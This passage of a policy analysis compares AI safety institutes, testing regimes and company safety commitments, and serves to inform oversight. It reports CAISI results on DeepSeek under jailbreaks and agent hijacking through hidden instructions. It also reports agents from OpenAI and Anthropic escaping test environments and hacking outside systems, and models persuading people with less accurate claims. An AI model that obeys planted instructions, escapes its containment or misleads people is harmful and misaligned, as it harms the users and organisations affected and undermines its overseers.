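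The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to obtain at least four things from a seller: a policy on acceptable use, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the two principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures.

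Paired prompts partly address the objection that nobody can measure political bias without first deciding what a neutral answer is. A tester might ask a model to write one speech for a tax cut and another against it, then compare the speeches' length and quality and how readily the model wrote each. This measures unequal treatment without requiring the tester to take a view on tax. The method works less well on questions where the evidence favours one side.

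OMB exempts agencies' work on general methods and standards for testing AI, so the order does not bind CAISI's measurement research. OMB also does not ask CAISI to check what the sellers report, and Hickok's main criticism is that companies therefore assess themselves. She writes that an earlier OMB memo called for independent evaluation when agencies buy AI, but the new one does not mention it for language models. Complaints from users usually go to the seller, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

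Her example is Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included her organisation told OMB that Grok had produced claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points used by Holocaust deniers. The government kept using it, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. xAI's published summary of a later version, Grok 4.1, does not contain the word "bias". Hickok is a campaigner and a party to the complaint, but the gap she describes is plain in OMB's text. The United States has moved the question of bias from a scientific institute to purchasing officers, who must rely largely on what the seller tells them.

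### What UK AISI kept

Britain's institute dropped less of its wider remit than critics feared. Its Trends Report of December 2025 still includes "societal impacts" as one of six areas of testing, and found that more than a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The institute's work on fraud and voice systems also deals with harms that ordinary people face. In early 2026 it published a method for measuring how far AI can help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime, and began a partnership with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. RealityTest, its test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, covers speech as well as text, uses five languages and is based on the ways real users try to find out.

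The most substantial of these projects studied political persuasion. UK AISI ran it with researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, according to the institute's *How do AI models persuade?*, and *Science* published the results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about topics from a politically balanced set of 707 issues.

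Participants rated their agreement with a set of political statements, on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. The persuasive effect was the difference between their average opinion afterwards and that of a control group, which had no such conversation. Participants had to stay for only two exchanges to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

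The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version by 8.6 points. The two are thought to be equally large, so the researchers attribute the gap to post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Size mattered less, as a model trained with ten times the computing power would gain only about 1.6 points. Using personal information about the user, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

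Inexpensive methods made small models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which is about the same as the older GPT-4o.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or what looked like facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on information, the persuasive effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told them simply to be as persuasive as possible. With the information instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The researchers checked 466,769 claims in all and found that the methods that made models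 more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The effects are likely to be smaller outside an experiment. These participants were paid to take part, while a voter at home can close the window or hear from the other side an hour later. But a month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that models did better than skilled human persuaders.

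The result for the small Llama model matters most to the dispute over remits. An institute that tests only the largest models before release would miss a small open-weight model that a campaign or a foreign government had tuned to persuade. This supports the critics' view that much of the harm depends on what people do with a model after release.

The institute's work on voters' use of chatbots belongs to the same line of research, and its Trends Report found that people increasingly use AI to look into political issues. Its staff have therefore studied political speech despite ministers' promise to leave freedom of speech alone. But Birtwistle was right about bias. As far as its publications show, the institute doesn't study whether the same chatbots treat some people worse than others.

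### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

CAISI returned to political speech in its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1), published on 30 September 2025. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, some public and others that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. The table gives the main results. The capability scores come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which republished them that December. Some of the security and political figures come from press accounts of the full report, by Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and in Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

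| Measure | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises solved (Cybench) | V3.1: 40% | GPT-5: 74%; gpt-oss: 50%; Opus 4: 47% |
| Software faults repaired (SWE-bench Verified) | V3.1: 55% | Opus 4: 67%; GPT-5: 63%; gpt-oss: 43% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | V3.1: 79% | GPT-5: 87%; Opus 4: 79%; gpt-oss: 71% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | V3.1: 78% | GPT-5: 92%; gpt-oss: 73%; Opus 4: 67% |
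| Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Hijacked agents that tried to steal login codes | R1: 37% | 4% |
| Hijack attempts that produced phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | Leading model: none |
| Answers in English that matched misleading party narratives | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% |
| Answers in Chinese that matched them | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% |

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In a *hijacking* test, evaluators hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, to see whether the agent abandons the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to abandon the task as the American frontier models. CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen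 by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Lutnick said that the report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind", which is fair for security and hacking skill but not for everything CAISI measured. V3.1 beat Opus 4 at mathematics and matched it on science questions, and it did better than gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, at repairing software. Part of the gap in the jailbreak results may reflect the American companies' filters. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, without any filters that the company might add to its online service, but nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can run GPT-5 or Opus 4 that way.

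For the political test, CAISI asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. It counted how often their answers repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it called "inaccurate and misleading", as quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST's headline was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models. V3.1 repeated about twice as many as the American models in English and at least four times as many in Chinese.

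CAISI's test of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, found an even wider gap between languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's, but they show how much an English-only test can miss. This matters most to institutes in countries such as Japan and South Korea, where people will mostly use the models in languages other than English.

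This work is hard to reconcile with a policy of leaving speech alone. Most people would call it a test for misinformation, a subject the White House had told NIST to drop from its risk framework two months earlier. CAISI can reply that many claims about Chinese history are either true or false, and that a government which censors its citizens has no right to have its version treated as one opinion among others. This is a good defence of the test, but it also supports asking American models about subjects on which American politicians would prefer a different answer.

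No American public body does so. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, has since tested both Chinese and American models. Fortune (2026) reports that its researchers gave identical political prompts to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The prompts concerned five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and five with freer ones, including Britain and the United States. The researchers worked from Australia, but American models sometimes behaved as if an authoritarian country's restrictions applied there, which the Board calls "censorship-by-proxy".

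## Voluntary cooperation or legal powers: the two cases

UK AISI and CAISI can test a closed model only if its developer agrees. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could change this in Britain.

Some people think the institutes have learned as much as they have because they depend on companies' consent. Others want laws that give testers a right of access, require companies to report incidents, and let a public body delay a dangerous release. A legislature could adopt any of these measures separately, and the case for some is stronger than for others.

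### Why consent may work better

A tester needs more from a developer than the model. It helps to have a version with weaker safeguards, a conversation with the engineers who built the filters, and an honest account of which internal results worried them. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it can't easily make the staff forthcoming. If the testers can also fine the company, its lawyers will want to check every answer. This is why Pralle and colleagues warned Germany not to put its institute too close to a regulator.

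The British record gives this argument some support. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests of unreleased models, all done by agreement with the companies. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators have also chosen to use Inspect, its open-source software for running tests. But judging the argument properly requires a comparison with a tester that has legal powers, and none existed until August 2026. Outsiders also can't see what companies have held back from UK AISI.

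Rules also go out of date quickly in this field. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, cite UK AISI's finding that Claude Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take people 20 hours. A parliament legislating in 2024 is unlikely to have thought of requiring that test. But an act can oblige developers to give access and leave the testing methods to the institute, so this is an argument against detailed rules more than against a right of access.

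### A voluntary window before release

Dean Ball, who helped to draft the White House's AI plan of 2025, and Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, wrote their article in May 2026. The White House was then considering a compulsory review of new models. They proposed a short testing period that would need no new law:

1. A developer whose model has materially new abilities gives it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release.
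2. CAISI tests it with objective evaluations that it has already made public.
3. If the model threatens critical infrastructure, public bodies or businesses, CAISI immediately tells CISA, the cybersecurity agency.
4. CISA's director decides whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the condition that the Homeland Security Act sets for emergency help.
5. If so, the director can draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public and private organisations find weaknesses, hunt for intruders and protect their networks.

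The scheme aims to give defenders time to prepare, and nobody rules on whether the model is safe enough to sell, which is attractive. Small businesses and local governments gain little from a test if they get the results after attackers have the model.

Ball and Frazier think companies would agree to federal testing because they would dread the headlines if they skipped it and attacks followed. They imagine a developer releasing a strong hacking model days before the November elections, after which the losing side could blame it for tampering with the count. CISA would have to protect what companies told it as carefully as it protects reports of software flaws from private researchers, or the companies would stop cooperating.

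The fourth step may be harder than they suggest. They argue that mass release of a model like Mythos would probably count as a "significant" incident, because even a couple of dozen criminals using one could do widespread economic harm. But a general rise in the risk of attack is not obviously a "specific" incident, and a cautious official might wait for an actual incident.

Their account of companies' motives also complicates the case for voluntary cooperation. They write that one reason for companies to accept the window is that a voluntary system is the most likely way to keep a compulsory one "off the table". If so, the voluntary system works partly because companies fear a law, and companies would have less reason to cooperate if Congress permanently ruled one out.

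### What an American president may require

Ball and Frazier also argue that the president probably cannot order companies to submit their models for review, though they allow that this is hard to judge until the administration explains its reading of the law. They quickly dismiss two statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because using either would require a stretched interpretation that courts would probably reject.

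Ball and Frazier examine the Defense Production Act of 1950 in more detail, which Biden used for his order on AI testing in 2023. Title I lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and give them priority. Title III offers loans, grants and other incentives to produce critical goods. Neither covers the inspection of a commercial product. Title VII lets the government gather information from industry, including by taking testimony and inspecting "books, records and properties". The usual purpose is to find weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war, and Ball and Frazier conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model doesn't fit that purpose.

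They are probably right about handing over a model, but requiring a company to report the results of its own safety tests looks more like inspecting its records. Biden's order imposed such a requirement, and Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the point.

The article's list of statutes omits export controls, which the Commerce Department used five weeks after its publication to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The American government can therefore take a model off the market without having a clear right to examine it first. This is a poor combination, because the government can force a withdrawal when it may know little about the model. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complains that officials justified the controls with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. According to Anthropic, government officials had earlier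 tested the model and given assurances that it was safe.

### Compulsion and political control

Another argument for voluntary testing is that governments could use the power to approve AI models to control their answers. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), an article for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites China as a warning. In 2022 Beijing required internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it told companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering generative AI to the public. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model's answers suited "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing.

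Loesel expects the same drift in Washington. One administration might ask for safeguards against cyber weapons, and a later one might tell a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". He would rather keep CAISI's voluntary tests and adopt Ball and Frazier's window.

The Chinese case supports his argument less than he thinks, because China's government controlled what newspapers and websites could publish long before it began registering algorithms, and Chinese courts do not restrain the Communist Party in such matters. But he is right about leverage. A company that can't earn money from a model until an official approves it has good reason to agree to whatever the official asks. The Trump administration had already set a test of "ideological neutrality" for the models that federal agencies buy.

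Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, shares Loesel's dislike of approval before release. He predicts that an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration would fall under the influence of the companies it regulates and punish ones out of political favour. Yet he concludes that the "voluntary" system of 2026 may be worse. A formal licensing agency must work within limits set by Congress, give public reasons tied to specific risks, and allow appeals. After the export controls, Anthropic had to negotiate in private with the White House, and nobody outside knew what had made its models too dangerous or what would make them safe. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and subjects officials to constitutional checks. He points to the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as one alternative already before Congress.

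In 2026 there was compulsion in the United States without a statute, and with fewer safeguards than a statute would normally contain. This changes the American argument a good deal, because people who fear political control often assume that compulsion requires a statute.

### The case for legal powers

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, comes from the opposite end of politics but asks for something similar. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to a president doing this alone and in secret. The administration completed its framework for frontier models in August 2026 but would not publish it. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner"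 with early access to a new model before an election, while the Democrats have to wait.

He wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and perhaps to give the president a temporary power to restrict one. The government would have to disclose any restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the president used and would also cover open-weight models.

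In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, laid the technical groundwork for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory. In a summary for the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, she explains that the order sets up a government benchmark to measure when a model has passed a dangerous threshold, and that the same section rules out mandatory licensing. She considers this a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. A measured threshold would also partly answer Loesel, because an official who wanted to block a model for its opinions would have to show that it had dangerous abilities. This protection would be weaker if the threshold stayed secret.

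In Britain the argument is more about access. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) praises UK AISI's work but notes that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The last of these matters most, because the developer's view currently prevails when the assessments differ.

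That September, the White House asked the leading American companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute waited 17 days for access to resume. A British right of access might not have helped much, because the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and the American government has far more power over them. The committee itself notes that firms based in the United States and China build most of the best models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a company might then release its models later in Britain than elsewhere.

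A duty to report incidents is easier to defend because it doesn't make companies wait for permission and gives officials little leverage over what a model may say. It would also cover events that no outside tester sees, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from an internal test in July 2026. Voluntary disclosure is flawed because a company that reports promptly gets bad press that a quieter rival avoids.

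The case for a power to delay is strongest for open-weight models, since nobody can recall one after its release. The committee's list of ten gaps in British law includes the lack of a power to halt deployment and weak safeguards for "irreversible release". A government could still act after release if a model stays on the developer's servers, so it has less need to delay every such model in advance.

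Some people in the industry also want governments to step in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on them in September 2026 to "pace the frontier". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that some people in the AI companies had said that "intervention is needed", according to a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). These companies also have commercial reasons to prefer a common rule. It would stop a less careful competitor from getting ahead, and they can afford compliance better than smaller firms can, so their support doesn't remove Londoño's worry about capture.

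### Britain's promised law

Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, and made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. In its reply to the Commons science committee, the new government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would consult on proposals shortly. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records the government's further promise to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers.

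That wording shows that an institute can have a basis in law without the power to compel anyone. A law can protect an institute from abolition, fix its duties and give it a budget while leaving companies free not to cooperate. The press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill that would have gone further, making companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and turning the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

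The government never introduced the bill. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, a junior minister in Kyle's department, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave much the same answer the following April to a question about compulsory safety assessments, and described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions. Regulation at the point of use is sensible for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it is less useful against a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

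Parliament pressed harder after the incidents of that summer. On 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether ministers were considering statutory requirements. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reported that the committee, which draws members from both Houses and several parties, wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" and regulation of the whole AI supply chain.

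Ministers became more open to legislation without committing to any. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the task with that of the first factory inspectors, appointed in 1833 because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone able to enforce them. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. This is a good lesson, but the inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas UK AISI has experts but no right of entry.

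According to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), the government had introduced no bill on frontier developers by mid-October. It had new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the position at the end of November. Burnham wants an international agreement under which developers report incidents quickly and independent experts check how companies manage risks. He told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies. For now, he has "asked" companies to be transparent and has offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation.

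The nearest legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would require essential services, data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. These are mostly the potential victims of a rogue AI agent rather than its developers. The Cabinet Office has said the government will consider whether the bill's rules could also help to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. If they did, Britain might have a duty to report AI incidents well before UK AISI had a right of access.

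### Testing and policing under one roof

Even people who want stronger laws may not want the institutes to enforce them. If an institute helps a company repair its safeguards and later rules on whether they are good enough, it is partly judging its own work. It may also go easy on the company to keep its goodwill, or the company may stop asking for help. But a regulator that relies on an institute it does not control may get the findings too late.

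One way to divide the work is to separate investigation from regulation, as British aviation does. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to reach a crash site and examine the wreckage, but its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The law limits disclosure of what witnesses tell it, so that they can speak freely. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. On this pattern, UK AISI would gain a right of access, and another body, perhaps the one the human rights committee wants, would decide whether to delay a model.

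The difficulty is deciding what the tester should tell the regulator. Anonymising the findings, as Pralle and colleagues proposed for Germany, would protect companies' candour, but a regulator can't delay a model it can't identify. A better rule might be for the tester to keep ordinary findings confidential and pass on only those above a threshold known in advance. Companies would then be more guarded about findings near the threshold, though probably less guarded about others. Both bodies would also need specialists, who are scarce.

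Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another division of work that avoids compelling developers. UK AISI would help set the requirements for testing AI in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify private firms that met them. Government buyers could then choose from a list of approved testers. The scheme would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and it would not give anyone the right to see a model before its release.

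### Duties that already exist

The European Union and three American states have passed laws, while Britain has debated one. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the powers that the European Commission gained on 2 August 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares the state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois audits.

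| Law | Main duties and powers | Who enforces it | Role for an institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Providers of the riskiest models must assess risks and report serious incidents; the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | The AI Office is both evaluator and enforcer |
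| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | State attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | No testing role; CAISI guidance may inform companies' frameworks |
| New York RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | State attorney general, with an oversight office in the financial regulator | No testing role |
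| Illinois SB 315; from January 2027 | Similar to California and New York, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | State authorities | Private auditors do the checking |

The American laws require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but none of them gives government scientists access to test the models. New York's law applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not cover a small company with a dangerous model, though it covers most of the firms whose models UK AISI and CAISI test.

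Only the European law combines a right to examine a model with the power to restrict it. That law may soon face its first serious test. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

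The Commission's powers may start too late. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption applies to the tests in question. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which these agents caused damage. The Commons business committee wants Britain to control training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release. Those controls would cover that stage, but they would also involve the state more closely in the laboratories' work than any of these four laws does.

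### Bills before Congress

The bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would give CAISI a basis in statute and a larger budget. The statutory basis would address the complaint that a commerce secretary can remake the centre with a press release, but it would not by itself give CAISI the power to demand models.

Other proposals would create such powers. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in a federal testing programme and supply information about their models on request. Those that did not comply could not deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill places the programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear laboratories, rather than in CAISI. Its sponsors seem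 to have valued experience in handling dangerous secrets over experience in working with industry.

Conner also describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the risks of frontier models and the government's power to restrict them. All these bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

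### What evidence would decide between them

Europe and Britain now offer something close to a natural comparison, since both deal with the same companies and often the same models, but only Europe has legal powers. The case for voluntary cooperation would be stronger if UK AISI kept receiving models earlier than the AI Office, with more help from the developers' engineers. It would be stronger still if companies changed or postponed releases because of the institute's findings even when this significantly hurt their business, since agreeing to small filter repairs shows little.

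The case for legal powers would be stronger if the Commission's investigations uncovered important facts that the companies had not volunteered to any institute. It would also be stronger if the public kept learning of incidents from the victims before the developers reported them, or if a company released a model over an institute's serious objection and harm followed. Byrne gave a smaller example when he complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Whether this supports a right of access depends on what the company redacted, and someone independent would have to read the full text to judge.

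Companies have worked with the institutes while expecting regulation, so their good behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do if that threat went away. Loesel's warning about political control is easier to check. It will look exaggerated if governments with legal powers publish their reasons and restrict only the models that testers found dangerous. If the restrictions fall mainly on companies that have quarrelled with the government, he will have been right about compulsion, though the American events of 2026 suggest that the lack of a law does not prevent this either.

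## Whether companies keep their commitments and give access

AI companies deal with governments through public commitments and private agreements. Voluntary commitments usually involve many companies, and outsiders can compare them with what each company later publishes. An access agreement covers one developer and one institute, and most of its terms stay private. A company can publish an admirable safety policy and still send its models to the testers late, so keeping public commitments is weak evidence that a company gives good access.

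### The promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight commitments:

1. To attack their own models in search of dangers, and have outsiders do so too (*red-teaming*).
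2. To share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. To protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and from insiders.
4. To reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities.
5. To help people recognise sound and images made with AI.
6. To report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are.
7. To do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
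8. To use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The institutes did not help draft this list, because none existed until that November. The July version covered only models more powerful than the best then on the market, such as GPT-4, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. A company could therefore release a smaller model with one dangerous skill without breaking its commitments.

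At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including Mistral AI, G42, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the companies also had to define thresholds for "intolerable" risks and promise not to develop or deploy models that exceeded them. This promise is more demanding than any on the White House list because it includes a condition for stopping. But each company sets its own thresholds and could set them too high to ever stop a model's development or deployment.

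The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, and more organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). UK AISI then held a conference in San Francisco in November 2024, where companies and researchers discussed what a good framework should contain. Nobody gave it the job of checking whether the companies followed their frameworks.

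At New Delhi in February 2026, 13 Indian and foreign developers made two voluntary commitments of a different kind, which the Indian government announced (Fortune, 2026). One is to produce evidence on how people use AI in practice, to help governments make policy on matters such as jobs. The other concerns testing models in more languages and local contexts, as ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reports. Both are worthwhile, but neither addresses dangerous capabilities, and TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risks.

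AI safety regained attention that autumn, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked other organisations. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to try to stop their tools from breaking into systems, and to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "almost like a constitution".

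### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and her colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, produced the most careful study of whether companies kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and applied them to all 16 companies. For the commitment on risks to society, for example, they asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

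The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These companies also have the most staff to write safety documents, which may explain part of their lead.

Security for model weights was by far the weakest area, with an average of 17%. The 16 companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points on its three indicators, and eleven of them, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, earned none. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so this is perhaps the most important commitment for national security.

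It is also the hardest one to measure from public documents. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish information. Some of the 16 companies also build few models of their own, so they have few weights to guard. The researchers accept all this and recommend, among other things, fitting commitments to each company's business.

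The scores can also overstate compliance. Companies partly control their scores because they control what they publish, and an indicator as loose as "advance AI safety research" is easy to meet. The method also cannot show whether a company did anything because of its promise. OpenAI and Anthropic would surely have red-teamed their models without the White House commitments. OpenAI's score of 83% is therefore useful to know, but it shows only that the company documented most of what it had promised.

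An institute could fill part of this gap because its staff can sign confidentiality agreements, inspect a company's protection against theft, and report only whether that protection meets a standard. But the White House created no way to monitor the commitments, and a company's dealings with an institute could have raised its score only if the company published them.

### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

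The Seoul signatories were due to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Two days before it opened, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, listed published policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the firms closest to the frontier had published a document on time. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung were not on the list, though it may have missed some policies.

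METR still tracks these policies and updated its comparison of their common elements in December 2025. The number of policies has since become weaker evidence that companies keep their promises, because California now requires such frameworks by law and a company may publish a new one mainly to comply.

How companies treat their frameworks is a better test, and their record on this is worse. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation some weeks later, despite the White House commitment on public reporting.

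Companies argue for loosening their rules on the grounds that if one developer stops and its rivals don't, a less careful developer will release the dangerous model anyway. That may well be true, but it was just as true when they made the commitments. A commitment that lapses when competition gets hard is of little use to a government, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Each company also writes its own framework, so it can usually revise a commitment before it would have to break it.

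### How an access agreement works

Access agreements ask for less than the Seoul commitments. A developer doesn't promise to stop anything, only to let government staff look. The fullest official account of the American terms is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a short release of 5 May 2026 that announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. From it one can reconstruct the usual course of a test:

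1. The developer gives CAISI a model that the public cannot yet use. CAISI may also test models after release.
2. For tests of national-security risks, the developer frequently reduces or removes the safeguards.
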